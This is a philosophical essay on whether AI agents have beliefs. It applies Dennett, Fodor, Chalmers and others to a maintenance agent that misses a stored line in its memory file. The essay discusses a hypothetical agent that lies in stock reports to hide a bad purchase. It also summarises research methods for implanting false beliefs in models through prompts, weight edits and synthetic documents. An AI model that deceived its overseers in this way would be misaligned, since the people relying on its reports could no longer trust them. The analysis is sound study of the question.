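A realist like Fodor would say that the staff haven't finished their work. He thinks the pattern in behaviour reflects a cleaner inner pattern, which slips and distractions obscure. At most one description can match that inner pattern, and an engineer should open the file and the logs to find out which, if any, does.

Dennett thinks there could be two equally real patterns in a person's behaviour, with no deeper fact about which one gives their real beliefs. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman, Ella, differently, and both predict her behaviour well for years. Brown then predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones can treat his own mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether Ella would order steak or lobster.

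An instrumentalist can pick the description that suits the job without deciding between Fodor and Dennett. The fresh-seals description is easier to use, but the old-size description leads to 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 actions. Those 20 mistakes matter far more than 60 bits if a wrong seal could flood the factory, but they may not if the worst result is a needless delivery.

The tie in the bit count depends on the length of the record. Each description is counted once, but corrections add bits as long as the record grows. If both success rates held for 10,000 actions, the old-size description would need a total of 4,890 bits and the fresh-seals description 5,434. With only 100 actions, neither would save enough bits to make up for its own length. A tie on a single record is therefore a reason to collect more data before concluding that there is no fact of the matter. Dennett claims only that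 in some cases neither interpretation would ever do better than the other, and a numerical example can't show how common such cases are.

Dennett leaves others to decide whether his view is a kind of realism or instrumentalism. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how realist the view is and proposes a stronger test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern in a full sense, a short program can interpret it that way. For the maintenance agent, such a program would have to derive "believes P" from the physical record without a long list of special cases.

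### Purpose, range and stopping point

Instrumentalism places almost no constraints on the agent's design. The agent could run on a language model, a set of hand-written rules or even Block's giant table, provided that ascribing beliefs to it is useful. The constraints apply mainly to the person who makes the ascription. An engineer who uses Newton's mechanics, Dennett's example of a handy oversimplification, knows what she is calculating, at what speeds the answers stop being good enough, and when to switch to Einstein's theory. Someone who ascribes beliefs to the agent should likewise be able to say what she is using the ascription for, when it stops being good enough for that purpose, and when to switch to another description. Otherwise, no evidence could show that the ascription had stopped being useful.

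If an agent's retrieval step finds line 214 for "seals" but not for "gaskets", an operator, an auditor and a developer might describe the agent differently.

| User | Description | Purpose | Range | When to drop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | It believes that the spares are the old size | To predict its orders | Routine repairs to pump 7 | More than one order in twenty goes against it |
| Auditor | It believed this when it wrote the stock report | To decide whether the report was honest | That report and the records behind it | The log shows that line 214 never reached the model |
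| Developer | It lacks the belief when people write "gaskets" | To find failures of retrieval | This version of the agent | A description of the search predicts the failures better |

An instrumentalist sees no conflict between the operator and the developer as long as each stays within the stated range, even though they seem to contradict each other. The repair requests the operator receives always say "seals", so the developer's discovery doesn't make the operator's forecasts any worse.

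A belief ascription made for one purpose can mislead when someone uses it for another. The operator might write in a weekly note that the agent "knew" the spares were the old size, meaning only that its orders were easy to predict. If the auditor copies this into her findings, she is treating an aid to forecasting as evidence of deceit. The note is poor evidence of that, because an agent whose orders were predictable all month may still have written one report without the relevant line in front of it.

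### Why false ascriptions would predict so well

If there are no beliefs, it is surprising that ascribing them predicts what people and machines do. Dennett considers a reply that the philosopher Richard Rorty might give, that this success is partly an illusion that people who talk this way encourage in one another. He answers that astrologers also have an elaborate system and a loyal following, but people have got rich only by selling astrology, not by betting on it. Predictions about the maintenance agent are easier to test than predictions about most human affairs, since the staff can count how many of its orders matched the forecast.

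A hard instrumentalist can reply that false theories such as Newton's often predict well. She can also explain the success without mentioning beliefs. Developers trained and adjusted the agent until it handled parts sensibly, and anything that handles parts sensibly will do much of what a believer would do. Dennett makes a similar point about natural selection, which can produce an orderly pattern that isn't explicitly represented anywhere inside the system. A bird's wing, for example, conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. So good predictions don't show that the agent has a sentence in a belief box.

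Successful predictions suggest that the agent has something that the ascription picks out. Newton's mechanics works because it is nearly right at ordinary speeds, and physicists can show why. Likewise, "the agent believes P" may work because the agent's orders, reports and corrections depend on the size of the spares as a believer's would. A soft instrumentalist will say that the ascription means only that they depend on it in this way.

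She can add that such a pattern affects what happens. Dennett imagines a restaurant with a sign in English offering a free lunch, which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The best predictor of the difference is what the sign leads passers-by to believe, and its colour and lettering matter much less. A hard instrumentalist can accept all this and still refuse to call the pattern "belief", but her disagreement with the soft instrumentalist then looks much like the dispute over whether there are solid tables.

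### Whether a useful ascription needs a user who believes

Calling an ascription useful seems to presuppose a user. The technician relies on her forecast because she believes it and wants the pump to run. If hard instrumentalism is right, that explanation of her behaviour is strictly false too, and it becomes unclear what "useful" means.

The easiest way to avoid this problem is to be a hard instrumentalist only about machines. The technician then has real beliefs, and the agent doesn't. This is consistent, but it needs a reason for treating the two differently. If the reason is that the agent's behaviour fits the pattern less closely, it will stop holding as agents improve. If the reason is that the agent lacks conscious experience or the right inner representations, the instrumentalist is relying on a wide dispositionalist or representationalist theory of belief.

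A hard instrumentalist about everybody could try to define usefulness without referring to a believer. The number 669 is smaller than 1,000 whoever does the counting. A stock-control program that used the old-size description could keep the right seals in the warehouse more often than one that ignored it, and we can see this without ascribing beliefs to either program. But keeping the right seals is a success only if somebody wants them. The hard instrumentalist can call that person's wants another useful posit, and must then say to whom it is useful. Soft instrumentalists avoid this regress because they hold that the technician's beliefs and wants are as real as any others.

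### Accusing an agent of lying

Calling the agent's false stock report about pump 7 a lie implies that the agent believed something else, and benchmarks such as MASK rest on the same assumption. If the belief is only a useful fiction, the lie appears to be one too, and a fiction is a poor basis for penalising a supplier or withdrawing a product.

A hard instrumentalist can restate the accusation in terms of what happened. The agent told the manager that the spares would fit, ordered new seals the same afternoon, and gives false reports of this kind mainly when the truth would expose a bad purchase. The staff can check each of these claims, and together they justify no longer trusting the reports and looking for a cause in the agent's training. This version leaves out blame, which many people won't mind when the agent is a machine. But a hard instrumentalist about everybody has to treat a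 mechanic who deceives her manager the same way, and few people would accept that she had merely behaved as if she were lying.

Soft instrumentalists can still use the word "lie", since they think the belief is real enough to justify using it. Ties between interpretations are a more serious problem for them. On the old-size description, the agent believed the spares wouldn't fit and wrote that they would. On the fresh-seals description, it had no view about the spares' size and wrote a careless report. If both descriptions predict the agent's behavior equally well and no deeper fact decides between them, there is no fact about whether it lied.

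An auditor can handle this by calling the report a lie only if every description that predicts the agent well enough includes a belief that contradicts the report. In this case she should withhold judgment and look for tasks where the two descriptions lead to different predictions. Several more repairs to pumps that take the old size would help, because an agent that regularly uses the spares on those pumps evidently distinguishes seals by size.

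### Shanahan's shorthand and Chalmers's quasi-beliefs

Shanahan has no objection to saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park. He regards such remarks as harmless shorthand, because nobody takes them seriously enough to ask a watch to get the time right next time. He thinks people can talk about language models in the same way, as long as everyone understands that they are using shorthand. This is harder to keep in mind with a language model because encouragement, which is useless with a watch, sometimes works on it. For example, a model often reasons better when someone tells it to think step by step.

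Shanahan's main advice is to keep in mind how these systems work, and in particular to distinguish the bare model from the system around it. A model that assigns a high probability to the word "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" does not thereby know where Burundi is. Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole system has beliefs, though he denies that a simple question-answering program has them, because it can't check its words against anything outside them. Writing in 2022, he left the question open for more capable systems. The maintenance agent receives stock counts and photographs, so his reason for denying beliefs to the simple program doesn't straightforwardly apply to it.

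When Shanahan asks whether a system "really" believes something, he is asking whether we would still choose the word after learning more about the system, without assuming a hidden fact. An instrumentalist could adopt the same test and drop a belief ascription when understanding the agent better makes her unwilling to keep using it.

People who know that an expression is shorthand may still be misled by it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest that people may respond to fluent text as though it came from a human-like mind even when they know that a program wrote it. They think that grammar adds to the effect, because a verb such as "says" casts the system as a speaker with intentions. They accept that a system's behaviour can support an "as-if" description, but want separate evidence for each capacity that a stronger description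 would attribute to it. As a precaution, the operator might write "its orders fit the old size" in her weekly note, which would be just as useful to her and harder for the auditor to misread.

Chalmers proposes the term *quasi-belief*: an agent quasi-believes that P if it can be interpreted, from its behaviour, as believing P. Interpretationists use the same condition to say what belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define the new term. Unlike both kinds of instrumentalist, he takes no position on whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. He can still assert that "the agent quasi-believes P", because the sentence is strictly true if the agent's behaviour fits, even if no machine has ever believed anything. The staff can therefore discuss which seals the agent will order without first settling whether it has beliefs.

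The prefix "quasi-" can mislead. People may start to say that machines have *only* quasi-beliefs, as if this had been discovered, but nothing in the definition supports the "only". The term may also lead people who see part of a human pattern in a machine's behaviour to expect the rest, when the machine may behave much like a person in one setting and abruptly stop doing so in the next. Chalmers replies that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for many quasi-beliefs, and that a system lacks them in areas where it is too inconsistent. That seems right as a matter of definition, but it doesn't tell the operator where those areas are, so she still has to find them herself.

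## Judging a stored proposition that has not been acted on

Line 214 of the maintenance agent's file, which gives the size of the spare seals for pump 7, has not yet affected anything the agent does. That doesn't rule out a belief on any of the accounts. A mechanic who read the size off a box a minute ago already believes the seals are that size, although she hasn't yet acted on it. If believing something required having acted on it, a belief could never explain the first action someone took because of it.

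On all the accounts, whether the agent has the belief depends on what would happen if the size of the spares came to matter. Past actions are good evidence of this, but an engineer who can inspect the agent's design has other evidence too.

### Beliefs that nobody is using

In "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994), the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished standing beliefs from dispositions to believe. Someone with a standing belief has already formed it and only has to recall it, while someone with a disposition to believe would form the belief if the question came up. The mechanic has a standing belief about the seals she checked in March. If the storeroom door behind her is open but she has never noticed, she has only a disposition to believe that it is open, because she would form the belief as soon as she turned round. She could answer a question about the seals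 or the door, so her answers alone may not show which state she was in before she was asked.

Which description fits the agent depends on whether the believer is the language model or the whole agent, including its file. The language model has not yet read line 214, so if it is the believer, it is at most disposed to believe P. If the believer is the whole agent, finding the line is more like remembering. The agent could then have a standing belief that P, but counting the file as part of the agent doesn't show that it has one.

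Tacit beliefs, such as the belief that 10,001 is greater than 10,000, are not stored as separate entries. Hartry Field (1978) and William Lycan (1986) both discussed the suggestion that people's tacit beliefs are whatever they can quickly infer from what they explicitly store.

This suggestion is harder to apply to a memory file, because a consequence may be obvious only from two lines that never reach the model together. Suppose line 80 records that pump 7 takes only the new size. Anyone who reads lines 80 and 214 together will conclude that the spares won't fit. If the search returns only line 80, the agent can't draw that conclusion, however good it is at logic.

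Computer scientists sometimes use "implicit belief" much more broadly. In "A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief" (1984), Hector Levesque treated explicit beliefs as those a system actively holds, and implicit beliefs as everything that follows logically from them. In his logic, a system can explicitly believe that the spares are the old size, and that they won't fit if they are the old size, without explicitly believing that they won't fit. The logic therefore doesn't require every reasoner to explicitly believe all the consequences of its beliefs. But the implicit beliefs describe what the world would be like if the explicit ones were true, and that is a poor guide to what the agent will do. The logic also takes the explicit beliefs as given, so it can't show whether an unread line is one of them.

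Unlike line 214, the chess program that brings its queen out early has the behaviour but no stored sentence expressing it. Dennett took the example from a programmer who complained that a rival's program "thinks" it should get its queen out early. An opponent can use this remark to prepare an attack on the queen. But nothing in the example suggests that the program would defend this policy or draw conclusions from it. A dispositionalist can therefore say that the program has one of the dispositions that make up the belief and lacks most of the others.

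Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a representationalist needs explicit representations only for the thoughts that take part in reasoning. The program represents the positions of the pieces and works out its moves from them. Its habit with the queen results from these calculations and need not be a step in any of them. Fodor can therefore explain the habit without a stored sentence, but he still needs to explain when a stored sentence takes part in reasoning, which is the difficulty with line 214.

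### How the agent finds its memories

Most language agents can't give the model their whole memory at every step, so they have to select part of it. An influential early design comes from "Generative Agents" (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues put characters run by a language model in a simulated town called Smallville. As *AI Wellbeing* explains, each character recorded its observations as sentences in a "memory stream". The program scored each memory for recency, importance and relevance. The recency score fell with the time since the character had last retrieved the memory. The language model rated importance, and relevance measured how close the memory's meaning was to the current situation. The program added the three scores and gave the model the highest-ranking memories.

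Later designs are more elaborate. In "A-MEM" (2025), Wujiang Xu and colleagues have the model write keywords and a description for each new memory and link it to related ones. A search can then return the closest matches and the memories linked to them. Some coding agents keep notes in ordinary files, which the model itself must search or open. The usefulness of a line in those files also depends on whether the model looks for it.

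Suppose the maintenance agent uses the older sum, with each score between 0 and 1, and the search returns every line whose total is at least 1.25. Line 214 is about three weeks old, so its recency is 0.1, and the model rated its importance at 0.2.

| What happens | Recency + importance | Relevance | Total | Does the search return line 214? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technician asks what size the spare seals for pump 7 are | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Yes |
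| A technician asks whether the spares will fit | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | No |
| The agent receives a job to service pump 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | No |

When the technician asks what size the spares are, the agent correctly answers that they are the old size. But when it receives the service job, it finds another line saying that spares are in stock, and it plans to fit them as if it had never been told their size.

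The agent's readiness to use the line also changes over time. When the line was new, its recency was 1.0, so the service job would have given it a total of 1.8. If recency falls by 0.5% an hour, it drops below the required 0.45 after about 160 hours. The agent would have fitted the right seals for most of the first week and the wrong ones after that, although nobody had changed the file.

If a technician now asks about the size, the search returns line 214 and resets its recency to 1.0. A service job an hour later will go well. A tester who asked first would therefore conclude that the agent had been ready to service the pump correctly all along, when her question had made it ready. She can avoid this by running the service job on a fresh copy of the agent that still has the old retrieval times.

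### What the accounts make of line 214

A dispositionalist has to weigh one good answer against a failure in the kind of work where the size matters most. Given the scores in the table, the agent is at best in between believing P and not believing it. The low score isn't a case of masking, since the search normally gives old and unimportant lines low scores.

Suppose an engineer raises the line's importance from 0.2 to 0.6. The line's total for the service job is then 1.3, so the search returns it. The dispositionalist must say that the agent has come closer to believing P, although nobody has given it new information about the seals. This sounds odd, but the manager wants to know whether the agent will treat the spares as the old size when pump 7 needs a seal, and the answer has changed. A wide dispositionalist would still ask whether the agent has any experiences.

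Representationalists can say that the agent had the belief throughout and that the engineer only made it easier to retrieve. Their account also explains why a single question improves the agent's work for a week.

But representationalists require more than a sentence with the right meaning. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. He doesn't claim that all four are necessary, and he leaves open whether such representations are beliefs.

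Yetman measures information by how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*),

where *H* is the average uncertainty in bits. Suppose half the seals in stock are the old size, and lines that give a size are right nine times in ten for either size. Before we read a line, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the size. Afterwards about 0.47 bits remain, so the line carries 0.53 bits.

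A street map carries information about the ink its printer used as well as about the streets, so carrying information isn't enough for representation. Yetman would say that a traveller's map represents the streets because it guides her through them, but does not represent the ink if nothing she does depends on it. Someone who could use the map only to mop up spilled milk could not exploit its information about the streets. The agent can exploit line 214 to answer a direct question, but this behaviour isn't robust, because the search misses the line when the question changes slightly, from "what size are they?" to "will they fit?"

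If an interpretationist says the agent believes P, its answer looks sensible and its service plan looks foolish. If she says it has no view about the size, the reverse is true. She could say that it believes P but forgets this at work, as people often say of one another. This describes the pattern briefly, but the scores predict more exactly when the agent will "forget". If neither interpretation proves better, she may have to accept that there is no fact about which is correct.

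Interpretationism has the advantage here of not counting every readable sentence in a system as one of its beliefs. If somebody copied an encyclopedia into the agent's file, we would not want to credit the agent with a million new beliefs before it could use any of them. A soft instrumentalist can also let the description of line 214 vary with the task. The staff can say that the agent believes P when they want an answer about stock, and stop saying so when they send it to service the pump. If they put the size in the service request, the problem does not arise for that job.

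### Indexing information to the task

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in "Fragmentation and Information Access" (2021), propose describing people by the information they have *for a given purpose*. Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", but agree at once that "dreamt" does. They have this information for the purpose of checking the word but not for finding one, so it would be misleading to say simply that they have it or lack it. A full description is a table that gives the available information for each purpose.

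The agent's retrieval scores almost determine this table. P is available to the agent when it gives the size of the spares, but not when it judges whether they fit or services the pump. This description is more informative than calling the agent an in-between believer, and it doesn't suggest that the agent is unsure whether P is true. It also removes the apparent contradiction between the agent's answer and its service plan.

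A table that gave every action its own row would fit anything the agent did and predict nothing new. The rows should therefore cover kinds of task, which the tester chooses before the trials. If the agent overlooks the recorded seal size when it services pump 7, "servicing a pump" is a useful row if it also does so at pumps 3 and 9. If it does so only at pump 7, the row is too broad.

Elga and Rayo's proposal suits dispositionalists and interpretationists because it can describe uneven behaviour without saying how the information is stored. Representationalists will want to know why the information is available for one purpose and not another. The agent's scores explain this in its case, but we would need a theory of human memory to explain it for the person trying to think of "dreamt".

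### The notebook and the memory file

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that stored text can count as belief. In their example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and sets off too. In their view, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They name four features of the case that support this.

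| Otto and his notebook | The agent and line 214 |
|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant | The agent searches its file before every task |
| He can get at the information easily | The search returns the line for a direct question but not for a service job |
| He accepts what he finds without further checks | The model normally treats retrieved lines as true |
| He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there because of that | The agent may have copied the size from a stock count it accepted, or a technician may have pasted the line in |

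Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the last feature, past conscious endorsement, is necessary for belief. A strict dispositionalist would drop it because it concerns the past, and applying it to the agent would also raise the question of whether anything the agent does is conscious. The feature requires Otto to have accepted the address, but it does not require him to have acted on it.

Line 214 does badly on ease of access, although the file as a whole does well. Line 80, which gives the size that pump 7 takes, may come up at every service and so may well count as a belief. Line 214 is more like a page in Otto's notebook that has stuck to the next one. He would find it if someone told him exactly where to look, but otherwise he would walk to the wrong street. So one can accept the argument about Otto, treat the file as part of the agent, and still deny that line 214 is one of its beliefs.

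Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold in *AI Wellbeing* that the best candidate for a language agent's state of believing P is having a declarative sentence with that content in its memory stream. Their main illustration involves a goal, planning a Valentine's Day party, which was in the initial description of one of the Smallville characters. The program passed this goal and a summary of important events to the part of the agent that made plans. The character then invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

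The goal had this effect because it reached the planning step. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the corresponding state for belief comes with the right dispositions, given how these agents work. That is plausible for memories the agent regularly retrieves, but their claim gives little support to calling line 214 a belief while the search leaves it out of service jobs. The form of the sentence isn't enough to make it a belief either. They take an entry that begins "You desire that" to express a desire, but the premise of a safety drill may be a plain declarative sentence, like line 214.

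### Facts trained into the weights

Suppose the agent's developers had instead trained the size of the spares into the model. The agent would have no line to retrieve, and P would be in the weights if it was stored anywhere. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network's weights encode its standing attitudes and its activations encode its occurrent ones. If so, a newly trained model could have a belief that it had not yet used in any conversation. But it might instead have learned to repeat P without being ready to use it.

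Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models believe facts that researchers have implanted. (Sturgeon and colleagues later adapted some of these tests for role play.) They used 24 false claims, which ranged from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity, and mostly worked with Llama 3.3 70B. They tried three ways of implanting each claim:

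- **Prompting:** They had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and used the most effective one.
- **Direct editing:** They used AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected weights to replace one association with another.
- **Training on documents:** They trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that supported the claim, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

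One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether a model would use the claim, the researchers asked it for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for commercial bakeries, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. They then challenged the claim by telling the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

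Direct editing did poorly throughout. Models with the persuasive prompt used the claims in their work but often abandoned them under pressure. Models trained on documents used the claims and mostly defended them, except for the least plausible ones. In a further test with six claims, the researchers had Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. Longer reasoning made little difference, and the model changed sides partway through in at most 10% of cases.

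Maintaining a claim under pressure is an imperfect sign of belief. In the debates, the opposing model was right and pointed out real contradictions, so a reasonable believer should sometimes have conceded. The trained models often tried to persuade their opponent instead. This shows how firmly they held the claims, but belief also involves responding to good evidence. Refusing ever to give up a mistake would not make a mechanic's beliefs deeper than her colleagues'.

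When the researchers labelled every training document as false, models still came to hold the more plausible claims about as strongly as they did without the label. Training a model to pretend that a claim was true did not have this effect once the instruction to pretend was removed. A strict dispositionalist can ignore how a model acquired the claims, but Lewis's interpreter, who expects beliefs to fit the evidence, would find it harder to explain why a model believed documents labelled as false.

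A fact learned in training can also be available for some tasks and not for others. Slocum and colleagues varied the diversity of the training documents while keeping their number at 40,000. Paraphrases of a single description worked almost as well as varied documents when the researchers asked the model about the claim directly, but much less well when the model had to apply the claim to something else. Narrow training can therefore leave a model much like the agent with line 214, able to give the answer but less ready to use it.

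*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a sharper split between answers and behavior. Training on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed how models answered directly related questions, but not how they behaved on later tasks. The measured change was in sentiment, and attitudes to factory farming may generalize differently from beliefs about an oven's temperature. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training on documents always produces beliefs that guide action.

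The model trained on the inverse cube law is the clearest parallel to line 214. It used the law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In Elga and Rayo's terms, the correct law was available to the model for criticism but not for calculation. This inconsistency did not come from searching a memory file, so perfect retrieval would not guarantee that an agent relied on the same beliefs in every task.

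These results are also relevant to the memory file, because a retrieved line reaches the model in its prompt. The agent might use line 214 and then abandon it as soon as a technician objected. But the prompts in the experiment usually contradicted what the model had learned in training, and a sentence about the seals in one factory does not.

### Whether finding a representation settles the matter

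Chalmers wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, a project he calls *propositional interpretability*. Its long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. He argues that this takes more than finding which concepts are active, since "kill" and "humans" may be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to identify the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that represents a war starting may believe that one has started, want one to start, or only be supposing it.

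Listing every line of the memory file as a belief in such a log would be easy, because the file already contains whole propositions in English, but the list would include the premise of the safety drill. The manager would also read that the agent believed P, but would get no warning about the next service job.

Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief-like representations are more demanding, because they include use. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain use as typically helping to generate the system's output. Line 214 may be accurate and agree with the rest of the file, but the system doesn't typically use it when the size of the spares matters.

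Similar problems arise with representations inside the model. Friedman and Duede recall that Levinstein and Herrmann found that an early truth probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones, so it had not detected truth in general. Later probes did better, but researchers can still mistake their own concepts for the model's. Probes of models trained on the board game Othello gave very different results when researchers looked for "my" and "your" squares instead of black and white ones.

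Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes can't distinguish believing a proposition from *accepting* it, that is, treating it as settled for some practical purpose. Suppose a technician tells the agent to assume until the next stock count that the spares are the old size. The agent might record this in the same words as line 214, and the assumption would affect its orders and fit its other plans. According to Friedman and Duede, philosophers tell belief from acceptance by changing the situation. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief should stay the same across contexts and respond to evidence. So we have to observe the system in many situations, with different prompts, tools and amounts of earlier conversation.

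The experiments by Slocum and colleagues support this objection. An ordinary truth probe classified most claims as true whether they came from a prompt or from training on documents. Only the behavioural tests showed that prompted models would often give up the claims. A prompted claim is at least somewhat like a working assumption, and the probe didn't distinguish it from something more deeply held.

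A stricter probe had the opposite problem. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects at a time and tested it on the remaining one. It detected most of the false claims trained from documents, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still believe a claim that the probe detects. The invented documents contained unusually many words that express surprise, and the researchers suspect that the probe was partly responding to them.

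But behaviour can leave the same ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Bratman's example of someone who believes that a ladder is stable but checks it before climbing, because a fall would be serious. If the maintenance agent asks someone to measure the spares before an expensive repair, it may have merely accepted P, or it may believe P and be careful. Raising the stakes is not enough to tell which. The tester would also need to see how the agent responds to new evidence, and whether it still relies on P after the technician's instruction has expired.

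Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can be useful, but want behaviour to guide them. They borrow an example from neuroscience about fish that use weak electric fields to find objects. Researchers had been applying signals to the whole fish, and learned only from watching the fish catch prey that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

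The disagreement with Chalmers is smaller than it may seem, because he defines propositional interpretability as interpreting both a system's mechanisms and its behaviour. He does think it is hard to understand an AI system without knowing its goals and its model of the world, whereas Friedman and Duede think researchers can answer many of the important questions about language models while leaving open whether the models have mental states.

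For the maintenance agent, neither kind of evidence works well alone. An engineer who read the file would find P immediately and might assume that the agent would use it. A tester who only asked for the size of the spares would make the same mistake. The engineer can calculate from the scores that the agent will miss the line on a service job, but she won't think to do so unless she knows that the agent's work includes servicing pumps.
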